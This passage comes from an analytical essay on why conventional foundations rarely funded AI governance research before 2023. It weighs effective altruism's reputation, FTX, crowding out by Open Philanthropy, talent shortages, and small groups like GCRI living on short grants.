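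Their objections were to effective altruism itself and had little to do with AI. Many thought it clashed with "trust-based philanthropy", which all 20 foundations had adopted or were adopting. They thought a funder could either trust its grantees or evaluate them rigorously, and that rigorous evaluation burdened charities. Some also saw the movement as white, elitist and dominated by people from technology companies.

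The complaint about burdensome evaluation doesn't fit Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants well. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million largely because it trusted Jason Matheny to run it. Several people who replied to Smith's post said that applying to effective altruist funders took less paperwork than applying elsewhere. A foundation could still have avoided AI governance because of a mistaken impression of effective altruism, but only if it already associated the two.

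Smith's interviews are better evidence about 2024 than about 2017. Smith published the results 16 months after FTX collapsed, and the scandal may have shaped what interviewees said. Trust-based philanthropy dates only from 2020. Some dislike of effective altruism was probably older. One reply to the post traced it to GiveWell's early criticism of well-known charities such as UNICEF and Kiva. The reply also recalled that the charity-rating site Charity Navigator had called effective altruism elitist, though this earlier quarrel was about how to judge charities.

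Many foundations were also not free to fund this research. Kyle Smith points out that a foundation's charter usually limits it to certain causes or places, and that boards seldom depart from the founder's wishes. A foundation set up to improve schools in Delaware would not pay for research on AI treaties, whatever its staff thought of effective altruism.

### The culture around the field

The people in the field could have put off funders who had never heard of effective altruism. Campos and Schiff trace much of the field's culture to transhumanism, which welcomes using technology to move beyond present human limits, and to an online community devoted to thinking more rationally. They cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". Donors in the field supported people without the usual academic credentials and built websites for sharing research that had not been peer-reviewed.

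Programme officers at conventional foundations would have found such work hard to judge, because they rely on degrees, publications and referees when they don't know a subject well. Campos and Schiff inferred this from how the field worked and were not reporting what reluctant funders had told them.

The governance groups were also more conventional than this description suggests. Most of the leading ones were at Oxford, Cambridge or Georgetown, and employed political scientists and former officials as well as philosophers. The European Research Council gave Bostrom €2 million even though he had spent more than a decade discussing transhumanism and other subjects online with members of MIRI. The culture was probably a bigger obstacle for independent researchers and small nonprofits, which didn't have a university's reputation behind them.

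### FTX and the movement's reputation

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, so the scandal could have kept funders away only in the last seven weeks of the period. Before then, Sam Bankman-Fried may even have improved effective altruism's standing with some funders, because he was a celebrated and very rich donor.

FTX's collapse hurt the reputation of effective altruism and its largest funder. Dustin Moskovitz said in 2024 that outsiders treated him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview, although he had his own foundation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told Ben Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage". Both men were describing their own experience, and neither said that a foundation had refused to fund AI governance because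 of FTX.

At least one large public funder was not deterred. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its joint programme with Open Philanthropy three months after the bankruptcy. The two had probably agreed on it earlier, but the NSF could still have withdrawn or delayed it. The rules gave Open Philanthropy no part in choosing projects, which would have made the partnership easier to defend.

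The effect of FTX's collapse on other funders is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy. The scandal gave funders a reason to avoid effective altruists just when they had new reason to take advanced AI seriously. A foundation that didn't fund research on governing transformative AI in 2023 might have been avoiding the movement, or it might have preferred work on AI's present harms, which Ford and MacArthur had already funded for years.

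### How one donor can drive out another

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) explains crowding out with two donors, Alice and Bob. Each is willing to pay the full amount a charity needs. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she can keep her money for something else, and Bob can do the same if he learns that she plans to pay. Each does best by waiting for the other, so both may hide their plans.

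GiveWell then described a real case involving SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use up to $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give it $1 million thought it could use up to $8.3 million. GiveWell also influenced many other donors, so its response would determine how much difference the $1 million made:

| GiveWell's response | SCI's total | Increase from the donor's $1m |
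|---|---|---|
| Count the $1m towards its own limit | $6.3m | $0 |
| Ignore the $1m | $7.3m | $1m |
| Split the difference | $6.8m | $0.5m |

GiveWell chose a compromise that in effect accepted 50% crowding out, meaning that half of the donor's gift replaced money others would have given.

Open Philanthropy took seriously the danger that its funding would deter other donors. In notes of a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali, Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded that people would have less reason to give if Good Ventures always filled whatever gap they left. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, worried that a reputation for filling every gap would lead other donors to avoid the causes Open Philanthropy liked, which could leave those causes with far too little funding in total.

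One remedy was to pay only part of a group's costs. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. But Open Philanthropy covered a larger share of the main governance groups' costs, paying for nearly all of CSET's work and most of GovAI's.

Ben Hoffman, a critic of GiveWell, doubted the reasoning behind such limits. GiveWell had suggested that Good Ventures' fair share of what its top charities needed was 50%. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Hoffman replied that the assumptions behind this figure did not seem to have been seriously tested, and that Good Ventures should pay substantially more. If no other donor was waiting to fill the gap, limiting Good Ventures' share left the charity with less money.

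These arguments also concern donors who largely agree about which charities are best. When two people use GiveWell's list, either one's donations can easily replace the other's. Ford and Open Philanthropy wanted different things from AI research, so Ford had less reason to see Open Philanthropy's grants as a substitute for its own.

### Whether Open Philanthropy crowded others out

Open Philanthropy's AI grants could have kept a foundation away only if it knew about them. Smith's interviews suggest that many foundation staff knew little about effective altruism even in 2024, although Smith did not ask about Open Philanthropy's work on AI. Anyone who looked into that work in 2016 would have read Karnofsky calling the cause highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists.

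Open Philanthropy's arrival did not drive earlier funders away. The Oxford Martin School's support for the Future of Humanity Institute ended by 2015, about two years before Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the institute. Musk moved on to OpenAI when Open Philanthropy had given only a few million dollars. As Open Philanthropy grew, recommended grants from Tallinn's fund rose from $2.9 million in 2019 to $19.4 million in 2021. That growth depended on the price of cryptocurrency, but crowding out would be expected to reduce the fund's giving.

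The sums involved also limit how much harm crowding out could have done. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded about $11 million for work that was clearly about governance, and its earlier grants gave CSET about $15 million a year. To leave the field with less money overall, it would have had to deter more than $26 million a year in funding from others. By comparison, Ford's entire technology programme had an annual budget of $14 million. Open Philanthropy could, however, have reduced the number of funders without reducing total funding.

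Crowding out did happen among donors close to the movement. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund made a deal to recover part of its grant for David Krueger's laboratory, and the Longtermism Fund expected large funders to offset its grants in a similar way. Much of the displaced money probably went to other work on catastrophic risks, so crowding out may have deprived one group of a second funder without taking much money from the field.

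Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone and helped to build Tallinn's fund, has described a more direct way that Open Philanthropy kept other donors out. He said in 2024 that he had worked on both that fund and a later scheme, Lightspeed Grants, partly to bring in new donors, but that Open Philanthropy had declined to support this work and its staff had discouraged it. Moskovitz largely agreed that Good Ventures' position as sole funder had made it harder to diversify funding. He added that he felt the problem was starting to solve itself when FTX arrived, and became preoccupied with it again once FTX was gone.

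This first-hand testimony from a grantee and a donor is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy's dominance kept other money away. But Habryka had other disagreements with Open Philanthropy, which had cut much of Lightcone's funding. Open Philanthropy could also reasonably have thought that Tallinn was better placed to pay for a fund that mainly distributed his money. The donors Habryka hoped to attract were probably wealthy individuals, so his account is little evidence of why research councils and endowed foundations stayed out.

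### Whether it drew others in

Open Philanthropy may also have encouraged other funders by making the subject respectable. It clearly thought people paid attention to its choices. In 2016 it gave MIRI a grant of only $500,000, partly because a larger one might have signalled more approval than it intended.

Hewlett's $2 million grant to CSET is the clearest example in governance research. It came ten months after Open Philanthropy's $55 million, which had paid for an office, a staff and a well-known director. Hewlett could support a working centre without the risk of starting one. But the grant was for AI and cybersecurity, and it was only 2% of the amount Open Philanthropy had given CSET by 2021. Hewlett might have funded similar work elsewhere if CSET had not existed.

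The individual donors Open Philanthropy attracted tended to give through or alongside it. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes Open Philanthropy as partly an attempt to involve other funders, and names Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger and his wife, Kaitlyn, as participants. They, and later Ben Delo, added money but did not give researchers a second place to apply.

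Before 2023 Open Philanthropy put much less effort into finding donors than into spending Good Ventures' money. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that the organization worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of its history, and that many outsiders thought the two were the same. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving partly to correct that impression. In another announcement the same day, Coefficient Giving (2025) called helping more funders a longstanding goal.

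Open Philanthropy's efforts became more practical after 2022. In 2023 it offered to match other people's donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million, instead of supporting the fund directly. Open Philanthropy and the fund were also trying to separate, because their staff overlapped even more than the fund's public reports suggested. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Claire Zabel supervised the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, at Open Philanthropy while sitting on the board of Effective Ventures, the fund's legal home.

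In October 2025, Coefficient Giving appealed for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It was already advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and it invited anyone willing to give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. It had occasionally offered to match every dollar that grantees raised elsewhere.

Some grantees created a similar match themselves by limiting how much they would accept from one source. If a group takes at most a share *c* of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another funder lets it accept up to *c* / (1 − *c*) more dollars from Good Ventures, which is the reverse of crowding out. The extra amount is one dollar if the limit is 50% and about 67 cents if it is 40%.

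Coefficient Giving also argued that one donor's money is a poor substitute for another's in policy work, because a group's funding affects who will listen to it. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from European donors, and a conservative group benefits from conservative ones. If so, Open Philanthropy could never have met all of AI governance's funding needs alone, however much it spent.

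Coefficient Giving said it could usually point new donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures would not fund some good projects. If other funders had stayed out only because Open Philanthropy was there, they should have moved into these gaps. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from an appeal for money, and some of the gaps, such as conservative policy groups, would not have suited Ford or MacArthur either.

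### The simpler explanation

Most funders probably did not expect transformative AI soon enough to consider funding research on it. Berger recalled in 2026 that ten years earlier people had found Open Philanthropy's interest in AI safety "really weird" and asked why anyone would care about it. He was there at the time, but he was speaking after events had made the early grants look wise. He had been somewhat sceptical himself, according to Ben Smith.

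Even Karnofsky had long doubted that early work would help. When he made AI a priority in 2016, he thought transformative AI could plausibly be more than 100 years away. Open Philanthropy was willing to act on the smaller chance that it would come much sooner. A foundation that needed visible results within a few years had good reason not to act on that chance, even if it agreed with Karnofsky about the odds.

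Karnofsky's team also asked 35 AI researchers for their views that year, deliberately including likely critics, and 25 agreed to talk. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question. The large foundations' documents suggest that funders had paid it similarly little attention. If AI researchers had hardly considered the risks, programme officers who worked on civil rights or journalism were even less likely to have.

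The years after 2022 offer a rough test of both explanations. Effective altruism's reputation had worsened, and Open Philanthropy was quickly increasing its grants for AI policy, as Campos and Schiff note. If that reputation deterred other funders, or those grants crowded them out, they should have become more reluctant. Instead, the National Science Foundation, the British government and Schmidt Sciences all started programmes on AI safety, after ChatGPT and its successors had made powerful AI much easier to imagine.

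Changing expectations are only part of the explanation, however. Much of the new money went to technical research, and Ford and MacArthur still concentrated on present harms. The explanations also overlap, since a programme officer who found transformative AI far-fetched could easily have disliked a movement that took it seriously, and disliking the movement would have made an officer less patient with its arguments about AI.

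## Whether the shortage was of money or of people to fund

Open Philanthropy struggled for years to find AI governance projects it thought worth funding, and by 2021 many effective altruists believed their movement had more money than it could spend well. Meanwhile, small research groups knew people they could not afford to hire. Both accounts can be true because most of the money belonged to a few donors with high standards and small staffs.

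### Too few people and too few clear questions

In 2017 Farquhar suggested, in a piece republished by AI Impacts, that budgets for strategy research had grown more slowly than those for the rest of AI safety because the pipeline for non-technical work was "less easily specified and improved". A student drawn to technical safety could start with a doctorate in machine learning, but AI strategy had no obvious equivalent, since it draws on international relations, economics, law and computer science. He proposed setting up a master's or doctoral course at an existing university.

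The project manager of the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme, who also handled the institute's recruitment, gave a similar account that year. It said that most people who wanted to join the field, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for the time being. Someone first had to break huge questions, such as how the world should prepare for advanced AI, into ones that a lawyer or an economist could answer. Few people could do this, and past success was the only good way to identify them. The institute also needed managers and administrators, and had four such jobs to fill within months. The project manager later marked the account as no longer endorsed, so it is best read as one employer's view in 2017.

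In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance to spend money as quickly as it wanted. He gave three reasons. First, very few people shared its longtermist outlook. He put the number at a few thousand worldwide, based on an estimate of 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% of them ranked the long-term future as their top cause (0.4 × 6,500 = 2,600). Only some of those people had the skills for governance work. Second, he still did not know which nearer-term goals to aim for, even after hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Third, it was hard to write research questions that people without a longtermist outlook could usefully answer.

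Most of Open Philanthropy's governance grants had gone to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, did not share that outlook. Plenty of political scientists and lawyers were available to hire, but a funder that didn't know which goals would help could not easily tell them what to study.

One reader disagreed. While planning a policy project, the reader had asked staff at several groups, including GovAI and CSET, what research was missing, and they repeatedly answered that nobody was working out which policies would serve long-term goals. The reader had found it fairly easy to make progress on this. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree. If the reader was right, Open Philanthropy could have gained more clarity by paying for more policy research, though by Muehlhauser's account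 it would mostly have got more unconvincing work. Unlike the reader, Muehlhauser had seen the private work, but he was also one of the people it had to convince.

Open Philanthropy's list of its governance grants supports the idea that good people were scarce. Eleven of the 37 entries name the researcher who would do the work, and Dafoe appears first at Yale and then at Oxford. The list also points to a limit besides money and researchers, since it includes two grants from 2019 and 17 from 2020, a jump that Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth cannot explain. Open Philanthropy said its spending depended on how much staff time it could give to the subject, and especially on which opportunities happened to be available and discovered. Good projects could therefore have seemed scarce because grantmakers lacked the time to discover them.

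Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, later said that difficulty hiring grantmakers had held back his team's spending too. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

### The "funding overhang"

Benjamin Todd popularised the phrase "funding overhang" for the belief that effective altruism had more money than good ways to spend it. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he guessed that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes but were giving away only $420 million a year, or about 1%. He illustrated the growing gap with what he called "semi-made-up numbers":

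| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10bn | $50bn |
| Yearly income from it, at 2% | $200m | $1,000m |
| People in the movement | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75m | $225m |
| Left over each year | $125m | $775m |

About $16.5 billion of the committed money belonged to the founders of FTX, and it disappeared the next year. Without it, the surplus for 2021 would still be $445 million. A bigger problem for AI governance is that the model covers every cause the movement supported and counts only the movement's own members as people to employ. Todd pointed out that donors could also pay outsiders, such as academics, though he thought donors would still miss some especially good opportunities. He thought the scarcest skills were thinking of ways to spend large sums well, running big projects and evaluating grants.

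In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) named AI risk and governance among the causes with few or no organisations that could use large sums productively. He also reported that the FTX Future Fund, where he worked, had just rejected over 95% of the applications to its open call.

Those two statements are compatible because a funder can save its money for better projects instead of funding everyone who asks. Todd explained this in a later post, *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (2022), which argued against his own earlier term. A funder has a bar, meaning the least benefit per dollar it will accept. The bar falls when donors become richer and rises when they become poorer. For work on the long-term future, he guessed that the bar might have been 10 units of benefit in 2015, 2 at the peak of the boom and 3 after the market fell in 2022. A project worth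 4 units would have fallen below the bar in 2015 and cleared it in 2022 without improving. On this view, more money is always useful, but each extra dollar achieves less.

### Groups that had people but little money

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is the best-documented case of a group that wanted to grow and could not afford to. In 2018 it had about one and a half full-time-equivalent staff and a budget of around $140,000. According to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, it published six research papers and led an effort to inform the US Congress about AI and national security. Larks, who reviewed AI safety charities each year, had singled out the institute's productivity because its budget was about a tenth of its peers'.

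The institute then tried to raise $1.5 million to pay its three leaders for three years. It had $250,000, enough to pay two of them for 2019. One was Robert de Neufville, who had been its director of communications since 2016 but could only now work full time. Seth Baum, the institute's director, wrote in GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* that it already knew several other people, from junior to senior, who could contribute if it had the funds.

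Baum was asking for donations, so he had a reason to stress how much more the institute could do. Money also takes time to turn into research. In the first year of growth, the institute's budget rose to about $250,000, but it reported only five publications, including a book review and an essay for the general public. Baum attributed this partly to slow peer review and partly to the time de Neufville needed to get up to speed. By 2021 the budget was $400,000 and the institute reported nine publications.

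Asked in *AMA* for the institute's three biggest problems, Baum answered that it did not know the best ways to reduce catastrophic risk, could not take all the necessary actions itself, and lacked the capacity to do more. Money would directly solve only the last of these, and the first is much like Muehlhauser's uncertainty about goals.

AI Impacts was smaller still. In July 2015 it had $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and its $49,310 grant from the Future of Life Institute. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. She added that the project no longer urgently needed support.

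Even a funder could be short of money during the supposed surplus. In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund expected that it could spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, which was more than it had, so it applied to Tallinn's fund. Three months later, 80,000 Hours published its estimate of $46 billion. Most of that money was in shares and cryptocurrency that the donors had not yet given away, so it was not available even for small grants, such as $30,000 for a student.

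Examples of governance groups that closed before 2023 because they ran out of money are hard to find. Oxford's hiring freeze left the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, with money it could not spend. But groups that never got a first grant would have left little trace, so the lack of known closures is weak evidence that money was plentiful.

### What applications can show

Many applications do not prove that a field needs more money. Applicants asked the Future of Life Institute for $100 million in 2015, but requests take little effort to make and don't measure the quality of the projects. Applicants can also ask several funders for the same money. Suppose three funders each receive 100 applications for $50,000 each. The requests total $15 million, but if the same 100 people applied to all three funders for the same projects, they need only $5 million. If 20 of the projects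 are worth funding and 12 of those receive grants, the unmet need is eight projects, or $400,000.

Funders' changing standards are evidence that money was short. When the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, more than a quarter of its grants from earlier that year would not have met the new one. The projects had not changed, so the shortage of money made the difference. The Future Fund's 95% rejection rate is much weaker evidence, because the fund was trying to spend more at the time.

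A lack of applications does not prove that a field has enough money, either. A student deciding whether to start a doctorate in 2017 would have finished in about 2021 or later, and needed some reason to expect a job then. In 2017, Farquhar warned that the grants supporting the Future of Humanity Institute and many other researchers would end in 2018, perhaps leaving a "funding cliff". He also noted that the newest small strategy groups mostly paid low salaries or none. A cautious student would therefore have chosen another subject, and a funder five years later might have concluded that hardly anyone was qualified.

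The shortage of people was therefore partly the result of an earlier shortage of money. Donors could ease it by paying for training, as Open Philanthropy did with scholarships and its field-building grant to GovAI. Baum's *GCRI Receives $250,000 Donation For AI Research And Outreach* lists finding, training and mentoring people among the uses of the money. The institute's advice programme, open to anyone interested in catastrophic risk, reached more than 50 people in 2019. In 2021 it drew 96 inquiries and had participants from 24 countries, according to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report*. Clearly more people were interested than there were paid posts, though asking for advice is easy, and the inquiries don't show how many of these people were capable researchers waiting for jobs.

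### More money or more funders

A field could have plenty of money and still need more funders. Five donors who each give $2 million a year provide the same total as one donor who gives $10 million, but a researcher has five places to apply instead of one.

Suppose a good but unusual project has a 30% chance of convincing any one funder. If three funders judge it independently, its chance of convincing at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the three always agree, its chance is still 30%. Governance researchers before 2023 were somewhere between these two cases, because the main funders shared advisers and staff.

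MacAskill thought a variety of funders would also improve the field's thinking, because people who depend on one source of money may come to believe whatever helps them get it. He hoped the Future Fund's many regrantors would give unusual ideas several chances at funding.

Having more independent funders also raises the chance that a harmful project gets money. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of three does so is 27%. This is a serious drawback in governance, where even Muehlhauser often could not tell whether a policy would help or do harm. To address it, MacAskill proposed that funders and researchers consult one another and follow the majority view on risky projects, and he reported that all the major funders already coordinated closely. Such coordination makes harmful grants less likely, but it also makes a second funder less likely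 to judge a rejected application independently.

### After a rejection

Suppose that in 2021 Open Philanthropy turned down a political scientist who wanted $300,000 for a two-year project with one assistant. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant that year was about $60,000, and the median grant from Tallinn's fund to a governance group was $74,000. One grant of each size would cover less than half the cost. The political scientist could drop the assistant, cut the project to a year, or spend more time raising the rest.

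A research council could pay for the whole project, but the review might take six months and the odds of success were poor. An AI company could offer a good salary, but it would then have a say in what the researcher published. The FTX Future Fund was another option for less than nine months in 2022. Researchers had even fewer funders to apply to before Tallinn's fund opened in 2019.

GCRI survived without Open Philanthropy, whose list of governance grants up to 2020 does not include it. It relied on Tallinn's fund and on Gordon Irlam, an individual donor. GCRI's *January Newsletter* announced $90,000 from Tallinn and $50,000 from McCaleb for general support. Its *February Newsletter* announced $200,000 from Irlam for work on AI in 2021, equal to half the institute's annual budget, and the hiring of a full-time researcher, Andrea Owe. These donors let GCRI employ a few people, but it never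 grew to the scale of GovAI.

### Hiring a year at a time

Small groups could seldom promise anyone a job for long. At the end of 2019, 2021 and 2022, GCRI had enough money to operate for a little over a year. In late 2021 it said that further hiring would depend on fundraising. A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) described plans to continue the group's fellowships and retreat in 2023 only if it could raise the money, and to expand them only if it could also hire more staff.

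A new graduate might accept a job on those terms, but a professor with a permanent post or an official with a pension would have had good reason to refuse. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours found experienced people like these the hardest to recruit. Short grants could therefore worsen the shortage of people even when total yearly funding was adequate.

A group that relied on one donor could still avoid short contracts. CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, but its first grant lasted five years. It could therefore plan further ahead than groups with several small donors, though it was more exposed if Open Philanthropy changed its mind when the grant ended. A group with one main donor could protect its staff by asking for a longer grant or keeping larger reserves, but finding a second donor of similar size was much harder.

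Staff also left for reasons other than money. De Neufville left GCRI at the end of 2021 and Owe a year later, both to pursue other activities. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* says the institute had enough reserves to last until early 2024 and was not currently seeking money to expand. Its budget had fallen to $350,000, but GCRI did not attribute either departure to a lack of funds.

Dependence on a few donors also affected what researchers studied. GCRI wanted to compare different catastrophic risks and study how people might recover from a disaster, but most donors preferred to pay for work on a single risk. In 2019 its money was mainly for AI, so it did no work on the aftermath of catastrophes. In 2021, thanks to Irlam's funding, all nine of its publications were about AI. This focus was good for AI governance, but if Irlam had lost interest, the researchers would have had to find another donor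 or subject.
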